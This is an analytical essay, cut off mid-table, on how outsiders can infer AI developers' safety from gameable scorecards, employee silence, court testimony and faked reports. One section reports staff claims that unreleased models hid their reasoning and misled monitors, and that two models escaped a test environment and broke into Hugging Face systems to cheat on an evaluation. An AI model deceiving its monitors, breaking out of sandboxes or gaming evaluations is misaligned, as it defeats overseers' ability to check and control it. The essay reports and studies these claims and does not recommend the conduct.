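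This can lead observers to judge two developers of different quality as equal. Suppose the stake is 1 and the average gaming skill is 3. One developer's quality is 1 point above average and its gaming skill is 2. Another's quality is 0.36 points below average, but its gaming skill is 4. Gaming adds about 1.36 points to the first developer's score and 2.73 to the second's, so both get the same score, and observers estimate the quality of both at about 0.22 points above average.

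Gaming does this damage only because developers differ in how good they are at it. If they were all equally good, observers could subtract the same amount from every score and recover each developer's quality. The damage is greater if the worst developers are the best at gaming. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider this plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At a stake of 1, a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming skill lowers the share of the score's variance that quality can explain from 68% to 47%. A correlation of +0.5, which might arise because rich companies can afford both good safety work and good publicity, raises it to 85%.

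*Muddled Information* also points out a side effect of having a larger audience. A researcher who has quietly used a score for years may find it less useful once insurers and regulators adopt it too. If their interest raises the stake from 1 to 2, the researcher's average squared error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. (Quality has a variance of 1 here, so an observer who ignored the score would have an error of 1.)

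Higher stakes can help if developers can raise the score only by doing real safety work. Frankel and Kartik (2020) note, in slides on the second paper, that a decision-maker should give data more weight when the effort to improve it is productive. A scorecard that awards points for fixing faults found by outside testers will probably stay more informative as the stakes rise than one that awards points for having a policy on faults.

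### When observers gain by holding back

Observers can reduce gaming by committing in advance to give the score less weight. In the next table, "full use" means that observers give the score the weight b from the equation above, and "reduced use" means that they commit to the smaller weight that minimises their error.

| Stake | Weight with full use | Average squared error | Weight with reduced use | Average squared error |
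|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.16 | 0.771 |

The gains are modest, and observers have to keep their promise after the scores arrive. At a stake of 1, developers who expect a weight of 0.59 game their scores so little that observers would then do best to use a weight of 0.74. A regulator could commit to 0.59 in a published rule. Insurers that compete for customers probably couldn't, because any one of them would price its policies more accurately by using the higher weight.

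Observers can also hide what they reward. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. They also describe how American law schools responded to a well-known ranking whose criteria were public. The schools admitted fewer full-time students, which raised the median test score of those admitted, and created jobs for their own graduates.

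In one model, someone divides effort between two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. Suppose a developer has twelve weeks of staff time, and one point of progress takes a week on biological risks and a week and a half on cyberattacks. If a scorecard averages the two areas, the developer will spend all twelve weeks on biological risks and finish with 12 points in that area and none on cyberattacks.

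The scorer could instead announce that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which area counts. A cautious developer then has to prepare for either result. If it values every doubling of its score equally, it will spend six weeks on each area and finish with 6 points on biology and 4 on cyberattacks. The total is lower, but the developer no longer ignores one of the areas.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme does better if the scorer already knows which task is easier, if the developer doesn't much mind risk, or if the scorer has little need for balance. A developer that cares only about its average score would ignore the coin toss and still spend all its time on biology. Their comparison covers only schemes whose final reward is a weighted sum. A scorer who openly graded developers on their weaker area would get 4.8 points in each area from this developer.

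The observer could also see less of what the developer does. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives an example of a firm deciding whether to close a branch, and the same payoffs fit a regulator deciding whether to restrict a developer. Suppose two-thirds of developers are careful. A careful developer prefers to delay a model for testing, and a careless one prefers to skip the tests. Either type gains 1 from doing what it prefers and 2 from escaping restriction.

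If the regulator sees who skips the tests, careless developers will delay too, since they would rather give up 1 than lose 2. The regulator then learns nothing and does best to restrict nobody, which is the right decision for two-thirds of developers. Suppose instead that only an inspector can see who skips the tests, and the inspector reports half of them. A careless developer now expects to lose 1 by skipping, the same as by delaying, so it may as well skip. With 200 careful and 100 careless developers, the inspector reports 50 of the careless ones. The regulator restricts those 50 and makes the right decision in 250 of the 300 cases. Its average squared error falls from 0.222 to 0.133.

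The arrangement is fragile because the regulator has to commit to not looking for itself, and the regulator can't avoid seeing a public launch. The inspector must also report less often when restriction hurts more. If escaping restriction were worth 4, the inspector could report only one skipped test in four, and the regulator would be right in only 225 cases. Whitmeyer's main result, that choosing what to see works as well as committing to a rule for how to respond, applies to decisions with two options, such as whether to restrict a developer.

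If a scorer hides its criteria, a careful developer also can't use the scorecard to learn what good practice is, a disadvantage that these models leave out. Outsiders can't check a secret method for mistakes or favouritism either.

### The AI Safety Index

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) observes that credit scores, risk scores for criminal defendants and ratings of online sellers have the same structure. In each, an intermediary gathers several facts about someone and combines them to predict a quality that others care about. Scorecards for AI developers have this structure too.

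The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Three of the domains appear in the table below, and the others are safety frameworks, governance and *existential safety* (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). The institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

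| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
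| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's grade directly, because the survey fills gaps in the public record and taking part in it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people used its Grok model to make sexualised images of children, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall was due to the missing answers.

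The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, since it can't verify them. A careful company that says little may therefore receive the same grade as a careless one. A careless company may also receive a good grade by lying well, and readers are less likely to notice this error because the false report leaves no obvious gap in disclosure to make them suspicious.

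Evidence that doesn't come from the company helps. The current-harms grades draw partly on models' results in tests designed by outside researchers, along with reported incidents and military use. Meta scored above Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment but below it on current harms. The institute reports that Alibaba's test results were stronger than expected, and that one reviewer criticised Meta's record on children's safety. Models can therefore do fairly well when others test them, even if their developer discloses little about its own testing.

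Lobbying is also useful evidence, since companies lobby to change laws rather than to impress people who grade their safety. Reviewers found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved commercially or towards legislation. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. A careful company might oppose a law it considers badly written, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The index now grades companies on policy engagement, which gives them a reason to lobby with the graders in mind, or through trade associations that draw less attention.

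Companies can easily satisfy some indicators without doing any safety work. They can earn credit for signing the EU's code of practice for AI developers, or for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. Four of the nine companies had no published safety framework, and the institute says their only credit in that domain was for signing relevant commitments. As with the White House commitments, an observer can infer little about a company's conduct from its signature alone.

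The institute also keeps some of the index's criteria hidden, though apparently not to prevent gaming. Companies can read the list of indicators, but the institute sets no fixed weights and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This makes it harder for a company to work out which improvement would raise its grade most. But 35 of the 37 indicators are the same as in the previous edition, which lets readers follow a company over time but also gives the company time to learn what graders look for.

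### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only disclosure and does not judge safety. A *foundation model* is a large, general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering what goes into a model, the model itself and how people use it. Each indicator has a description of what counts as satisfactory disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six with help from AI agents.

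The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators between editions and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral were in both editions and lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), so new entrants can't explain the whole fall. Changed indicators could account for some of those losses, but not for cases where a company stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

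Much of the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came from asking companies for information. The researchers used only what was already public in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports and discuss them with the researchers score considerably higher, and concluded that the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts in.

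Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, these five are close to pooling, and small differences between their scores are weak evidence of how open each would be if openness put it at a disadvantage. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may demand more documentation than the public does, in which case a high score would reflect the type of customer as much as the company's own behaviour.

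A company could earn a high score by describing careless work in detail, so the score alone is not evidence of safe practice. A high score does make later omissions easier to interpret, because readers have more reason to ask why a company that normally discloses nearly everything has left out the results of one test. The index also shows that computing power is among the things companies disclose least, so outsiders mostly lack the measure that would be hardest to fake.

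xAI and Mistral are near the bottom of both scorecards, but an observer shouldn't count this as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a low score is three times as likely for a careless developer as for a careful one. An observer who started at 50% should fall to 25% after one low score and to 10% after another that is independent of it. If both scorers marked the company down for the same missing documents, the observer should stay at 25%. The overlap can be considerable. For its grades on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence behind SaferAI's own scores.

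### Safety tests that measure general ability

Scorers can test a company's models themselves instead of relying on its word, but they then need tests that measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether many safety tests do. It combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, and compared that measure with the same models' results on safety tests. On many of the safety tests, more capable models tended to score higher. A developer could therefore make its next model more capable, as it would have done anyway, and present the higher safety scores as progress on safety.

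If scores on a safety test have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, ability accounts for 81% of the variation in those scores. The other 19% covers everything else, including any work the developer did specifically on safety. The more capable model may be safer in some respects, for example because it makes fewer factual mistakes. That matters to a customer choosing a product, but it is weak evidence that the developer is careful.

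An observer can partly correct for this by comparing a model with others of similar ability. Suppose models at a certain level of ability usually score 75 on a safety test, and one of them scores 82. The extra 7 points are better evidence of safety work than the 82 is. The comparison requires results from many models, and a developer can still get a higher score than expected by training its model on questions like those in the test.

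Outsiders still use general safety tests to rate companies. The 2026 AI Safety Index uses four sets of them, including one from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked. The index now also grades companies on serious incidents and military use, and its reviewers described passing the tests as clearing "basic functionality". One reviewer also made a different "safety-washing" complaint, that some companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

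## Employees, leaks and court records

A developer's employees can see the safety work that outsiders have to guess at, and they may want to give outsiders a different impression than the company does. Some own shares and would like good publicity. Others have fallen out with a manager, or have come to fear the technology they are building. Outsiders can learn from what employees say and from how many say nothing.

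### When opposing interests bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether the truth comes out when both sides of a dispute can present evidence that each side can check. A decision-maker who knows what evidence might exist and what each side wants may need to hear from only one side, because they can be suspicious of whatever it leaves out, as in unravelling. A decision-maker without that knowledge can go wrong even when several parties compete to inform them, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

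Suppose a developer ran ten safety tests and its model passed seven. A trusting reader judges the model by the share of passes among the results they see. If the company publishes only the passes, the reader thinks the model passes 100% of the time. If a former employee who wants the company to look bad then publishes the three failures, the reader's estimate falls to the correct 70%, without the reader having to suspect anyone. But an employee who can prove only one failure lowers the estimate only to 88%, and one who hopes to sell company shares may publish nothing.

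Few employees can prove much, because the documents belong to the company. An account from memory is closer to cheap talk, although colleagues can contradict it. Resigning makes it more convincing, since the employee gives up a salary and perhaps shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026. The following month, he was among the former researchers who testified to the New York City Council. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk of losing control of AI was. A former employee's forecast of that risk may be sincere and well informed, but outsiders can't check it. They have a better chance of checking a claim that a company skipped a particular test.

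### What the silence of 20 employees is worth

Suppose 20 employees know whether their developer is careful. If it is careless, each independently has a 10% chance of speaking out, and if it is careful, none will. At a careless developer, all 20 stay silent with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An observer who initially gives the developer a 50% chance of being careful, and then hears nothing, should therefore be 89% confident that it is careful.

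Confidentiality terms can remove most of this evidence. If they cut each employee's chance of speaking from 10% to 1%, all 20 employees stay silent at 82% of careless developers, and an observer who hears nothing becomes only 55% confident that the developer is careful.

The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently whether to speak, but in practice the same events frighten all of them. Suppose that half of the time nobody at a careless developer dares to speak, and that otherwise each employee has a 20% chance of speaking. Each employee still speaks 10% of the time on average, but silence now raises the observer's belief only to 66%. With 200 employees, the figure would be only 67%, whereas if those 200 decided independently, their silence would make the observer almost certain.

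| Employees of a careless developer | Chance that all 20 stay silent | Belief after silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each speaks 10% of the time, independently | 12% | 89% | 0.054 |
| Each speaks 1% of the time, independently | 82% | 55% | 0.225 |
| Each speaks 10% of the time on average, with shared fears | 51% | 66% | 0.168 |

An observer who doesn't know about the confidentiality terms will still infer a probability of 89% from silence. This gives an average squared error of 0.331, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the silence.

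A dismissal could frighten all of a developer's staff at once. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned in October 2026 that their treatment could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. People who have just lost their jobs may have a grievance, and a company can dismiss someone for many reasons. But if the remaining staff believe the warning, they will talk less whether or not it is true. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people who know most may also have the most money and status to lose by speaking.

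Employees sometimes complain about careful developers too. Suppose each employee of a careful developer has a 2% chance of speaking out, because of a grudge or an honest disagreement, and each employee of a careless one still has a 10% chance. If exactly one of the 20 speaks out, the observer's belief that the developer is careful should stay at 50%, because this happens about 27% of the time at either kind of developer. If two speak out, the belief should fall to 16%, and if three do, to 3%. It should fall less if the three left together after the same argument.

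Employees may also stay silent because they doubt that colleagues will report. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who can mistreat several people, each of whom decides whether to report it. When a conviction brings a heavy punishment, the boss has reason to avoid mistreating many people at once, and each person is more willing to report if others will too. Someone who has been abused therefore expects little support and may keep quiet. Reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse can become common. One remedy Pei and Strulovici suggest is a smaller punishment. An engineer who has seen a manager skip one safety test could likewise assume that no colleague has seen anything similar, and so not report it.

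### Why a regulator should sometimes ignore a report

Legal protection for whistleblowers can increase the penalties for retaliation, but a regulator can also make it harder for a wrongdoer to know when to retaliate. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an organisation that wants to act on an insider's reports when the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the insider if the organisation intervenes. If the organisation acts on every report and never acts otherwise, each intervention reveals that the insider talked. The wrongdoer can then punish the insider only after an intervention, and so deter reports with little actual punishment.

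Suppose an employee values reporting a careless developer at 3, for the sake of a clear conscience, and would lose 5 if the developer retaliated. The developer threatens to retaliate if the regulator opens an inquiry. If the regulator opens one after every report, and only then, the employee won't report, because doing so would mean losing 5 to gain 3. Now suppose the regulator opens inquiries after 80% of reports and also investigates 30% of the developers nobody has reported. Reporting then raises the chance of retaliation by only 50 percentage points, an expected loss of 2.5, so the employee reports. The regulator has to ignore one in five true reports and investigate some careful developers, but it learns which developers are careless. The public learns less, because an inquiry should lower an outsider's belief that the developer is careful only from 50% to 27%.

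A staff survey can protect people in a similar way. Suppose a survey asks 20 employees whether managers have skipped a required safety test, and the software randomly changes about one in five "no" answers to "yes". A manager who sees "yes" beside a name can't tell whether the employee or the software put it there. The person analysing the survey can still estimate the total, because 12 "yes" answers suggest about 10 real ones. But even if nobody had seen a skipped test, the survey would show about four "yes" answers, and often two or six. The method is therefore much better at detecting a widespread problem than at detecting a single honest complaint.

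In the laboratory experiments of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, automatically recording some answers as complaints worked better than asking people directly, though participants also made some false accusations. In theory, letting people randomise their own answers should not help, because a frightened employee can answer "no" whatever the dice show, but it worked better than expected. In a survey of garment workers in Bangladesh, the automatic method nearly quadrupled reports of physical harassment, from a starting rate of 1.5%.

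### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and would change its paperwork. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Because Vox obtained company documents, outsiders could check this leak better than most leaks, but they could not find out what the people who signed would otherwise have said.

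Agreements like these make silence less reassuring, and they also affect who speaks. Former employees who speak out are more likely to be those who cared enough to risk the money, so they may be more worried than the typical person who left.

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that companies hold much private information about risks and have only weak duties to share it with governments. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them, and ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because much of what worried them was still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism,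 to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline and other ways to express their views, and that it had to protect its technology from hostile countries. It also said that 92% of the Fortune 500 used its tools, and argued that these companies would not do so if the tools were unsafe. This argument is weak because those customers can't see inside the company either.

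People chose whether to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show how common the signers' opinions were. Someone loyal to the company or content with its hotline had no reason to sign. But the letter was mainly about whether employees could speak, and the anonymous signatures are themselves evidence about that. An observer should use the letter more to lower the 10% in the example of the 20 employees than to judge whether OpenAI was careless.

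### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses in court risk prosecution for lying, and each side can question them and search the other's files. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the evidence included emails, text messages and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. People wrote much of this material without outsiders in mind, so it is harder to dismiss as publicity.

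The most specific evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn statement that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal board that assessed models before release. She said that the lawyers had not cleared this and that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth. She also testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

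OpenAI's public statements had given outsiders little sign of this. When the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs behind that decision. In its reply to the 2024 letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing the "safest AI systems" and mentioned a safety committee. A company can truthfully say it has a review board while its staff disagree about whether a particular model has to go through it, so outsiders learn more from a record of which models the board reviewed.

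Murati's testimony is still one person's account, and she now runs a competing company. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled colleagues about whether it needed one. An expert witness, Schizer, said that no board could accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra makes clear that he was assuming the facts the lawyer hoped to prove, so his testimony doesn't show that Altman did these things. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right.

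The judge also limited what the jury could hear. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Safety work unrelated to Musk's complaint, including anything OpenAI did well, had little reason to come up. Money and rivalry affected what did come up. Musk's side paid the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour to testify as an expert. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

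Rivalry also brought out facts that neither company would have volunteered, as Milgrom and Roberts would expect of parties with opposed interests. Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had disclosed, when he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, that he was starting an AI company.

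Lawyers also show a court the worst documents they can find, and a big enough search will turn up something bad at almost any company. Suppose one email in 10,000 looks damning at a careful developer and one in 1,000 at a careless one. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful should drop to 9% after seeing a damning email picked at random. If lawyers instead searched 10,000 emails and the observer knows only that they found at least one damning email, that confidence should drop only to 39%, because the same search would find one at 63% of careful developers.

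### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published warnings from more than two dozen people about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* notes that some sources thought the problem fixable while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit first and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

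OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In the replies these outlets quote, neither company disputed the claim that models had hidden their reasoning.

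Outsiders could check some of the background. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that it used heavily for its own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI had also acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. These admissions support the claim that the companies had powerful models they couldn't fully control, but they don't show how often models deceived their testers or whether executives would choose profit over safety.

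Two dozen sources would be about one in 200 people in a workforce of 5,000. To judge how common their worries are, readers would need to know how many people the reporters approached and how many of those were unworried. An auditor inside the company could find out by questioning a random sample of staff. Worried employees have more reason to call a journalist, and journalists have less reason to report that most staff feel fine. Loyalty discourages worried employees from talking, especially at a company that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic had the week before. Even an alarming leak may serve a company's interests, though, if investors mainly conclude from it that the company's models are extremely powerful.

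Several outlets repeated the story, but their articles all rely on the same set of anonymous interviews. A statement by a named employee is separate evidence. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, supported a petition about the pace of AI, writing that this pace pressures companies to cut corners on safety. He gave no example that outsiders could check, but he criticized his own industry under his own name.

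## Concealment compared with deception

When a developer keeps its test results secret, outsiders who know how common silence is remain uncertain but well calibrated. If the developer instead invents good results, outsiders who believe them become confident and wrong. Secrecy can also mislead people, and some lies fool nobody, so the effect of either depends heavily on what outsiders expect.

### Withholding, misleading and lying

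Suppose a developer's model refused 60 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. In Sobel's terms, "it refused 60" is the whole truth. "It refused more than half" is true but leaves other possibilities open, and "it refused 95" is a lie if the speaker knows the real figure.

A statement is neither true nor a lie if its words have no accepted meaning. For example, if a company calls its safeguards "robust" after its model refuses 60 requests, probably no one could prove that claim false.

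Sobel defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent a different one that would have brought the audience closer to the truth. This covers a lot of ordinary secrecy. By this definition, a careful developer that could prove its care but stays silent to protect a trade secret is deceiving outsiders if they still think there is a 50% chance that it is careful.

Sobel also considers a narrower definition, under which a message is deceptive only if it leaves the audience with less accurate beliefs than they started with. He prefers the broader one, partly because under the narrower one a message can be deceptive even when it doesn't influence what the audience believes. But the narrower definition is more useful for comparing secrecy with deception, because under it, silence that leaves an observer at 50% is secrecy but not deception.

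If every company calls its safety team "world-leading" and readers discount the phrase, the claim is what Sobel calls puffery, a lie that deceives nobody. A developer could deceive without lying by truthfully writing that outside experts tested its model before release when they had access for only one afternoon. Readers who imagine weeks of testing would end up further from the truth. Selective reporting can mislead in the same way when readers don't suspect it.

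The law can treat such statements as deceptive too. Sobel describes US Federal Trade Commission guidelines under which a practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer acting reasonably and the matter is important enough to affect that consumer. An omission can meet this standard.

### How much each one costs an observer

Let π be the share of developers that are careful. Suppose every careful developer publishes a good safety report, while a careless one fakes a good report with probability q and otherwise publishes an honest bad one. If nobody fakes, the observer can tell from the reports which developers are careful, so the observer's squared error is 0.

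If nobody publishes anything, the observer stays at π. That is too low by 1 − π for each careful developer and too high by π for each careless one, so the average squared error is:

π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π² = π(1 − π)

At even odds this is 0.25.

Now suppose careless developers fake reports and the observer knows how often. At even odds, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 1 ÷ (1 + q) after a good report. The observer is off by q ÷ (1 + q) for careful developers, who make up half the total, and by 1 ÷ (1 + q) for the fakers, who make up q/2 of it. The observer is right about everyone who publishes a bad report. The average is:

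½ × [q ÷ (1 + q)]² + (q/2) × [1 ÷ (1 + q)]² = q ÷ [2(1 + q)]

This can't exceed 0.25, because q ÷ (1 + q) is at most one half.

If the observer doesn't suspect faking, a good report raises their belief to 100%. The observer is then completely wrong about the fakers and right about every other developer, so the error equals the fakers' share of all developers, (1 − π)q. This is greater than the error under total secrecy, π(1 − π), whenever q is greater than π.

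| What developers do (even odds) | Belief after a good report | Average squared error | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| None report | No reports; belief stays at 50% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Half of careless ones fake, as the observer expects | 67% | 0.167 | Yes |
| All careless ones fake, as the observer expects | 50% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Half of careless ones fake, unsuspected | 100% | 0.25 | No |
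| All careless ones fake, unsuspected | 100% | 0.50 | No |

An observer who knows the rate of faking can learn more from an industry in which half of careless developers lie than from one in which everyone is silent. Individual lies can still mislead the observer, even though the observer is right on average. In the third row, a careless developer that fakes a report raises the observer's belief that it is careful from 50% to 67%. If every careless developer fakes and the observer knows it, the observer can't distinguish careless developers from careful ones, and the reports don't change the observer's belief.

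Total secrecy and unsuspected faking by half of careless developers produce the same average squared error. Under secrecy the observer is off by one half about every developer, while under faking the observer is exactly right about three in four and completely wrong about the rest. An insurer that knows it is uncertain can charge more or ask for evidence, but one that feels sure has no reason to do either.

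Trusting reports also does more harm when more developers are careless, because more developers might fake them. If 80% of developers are careful, secrecy gives an error of 0.16, while unsuspected faking by half of the careless ones gives 0.10, so observers are better off with the reports than with secrecy. If only 20% are careful, secrecy still gives 0.16, but the same rate of faking gives 0.40.

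### Observers who expect the wrong thing

Secrecy leaves an observer calibrated only if the observer interprets silence correctly. The observer who moved from the open industry to the secretive one misinterpreted it. If all developers were silent and half were careful, that observer's error would be 0.39, more than the error caused by unsuspected faking by half of the careless developers. Many people in the experiments on missing information made the opposite mistake. An observer who does the same and gives each silent developer a 90% chance of being careful has an error of 0.41.

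When a developer publishes no report, an observer can at least notice and ask what a missing report usually means in that industry. A convincing fake report looks like an honest one, so nothing prompts the observer to question it.

Observers can also be too suspicious. If all reports are honest but an observer thinks every careless developer fakes, the observer will see a good report and still put the chance that the developer is careful at only 50%. The observer's error is then 0.125, when it could have been 0. Too much trust can add more error. If every careless developer fakes but the observer expects no faking, the error is 0.50, when it could have been 0.25.

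But suspicion also gives the careful developers in this example less reason to produce an honest report, because they get only half the credit they deserve for it. A single exposed fraud could therefore reduce what outsiders learn from honest companies, even if those companies change nothing at first.

### Why lies work on some people and not others

In theory, people should ignore cheap talk from an opponent. Yet people do lie to their opponents, and it sometimes works.

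Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains how deception can succeed when some players are naive and others are sophisticated. His example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. If both sides had reasoned perfectly, and each had known that the other did, the Germans would have ignored the fake army and the Allies would have gained nothing by building it.

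Crawford's naive players start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a step or two beyond it. Some believe the message, while others expect a lie and do the opposite of what it suggests. A sophisticated sender works out which naive response is most common and chooses the message that exploits it. If most listeners expect lies, the sender can best deceive them by telling the truth. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting. His enemy takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught.

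The outcome depends on how many players are sophisticated. When most are, messages make no difference, so even a naive listener is safe. When few are, sophisticated senders can exploit naive listeners. A sophisticated listener may sometimes be fooled too, because they have to plan for a sender who is probably naive.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people trust too much. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose a number. Receivers did best by matching the true number, while senders wanted them to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version. In theory, messages should contain no information when the gap is 2. Senders in that version did exaggerate, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers chose numbers that were too high given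 how senders behaved.

A similar mixture of observers gives careless developers a reason to fake safety reports. Trusting observers believe every good report, while sceptical ones know how many reports are fake. As with the delayed release, suppose a full reputation for care is worth 4 and a partial one proportionally less. A careless developer that fakes a good report faces expected penalties of 3, and one that doesn't fake is recognised as careless.

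| Share of observers who are trusting | Careless developers that fake | Trusting observer's squared error | Sceptical observer's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 33% | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.227 | 0.156 |
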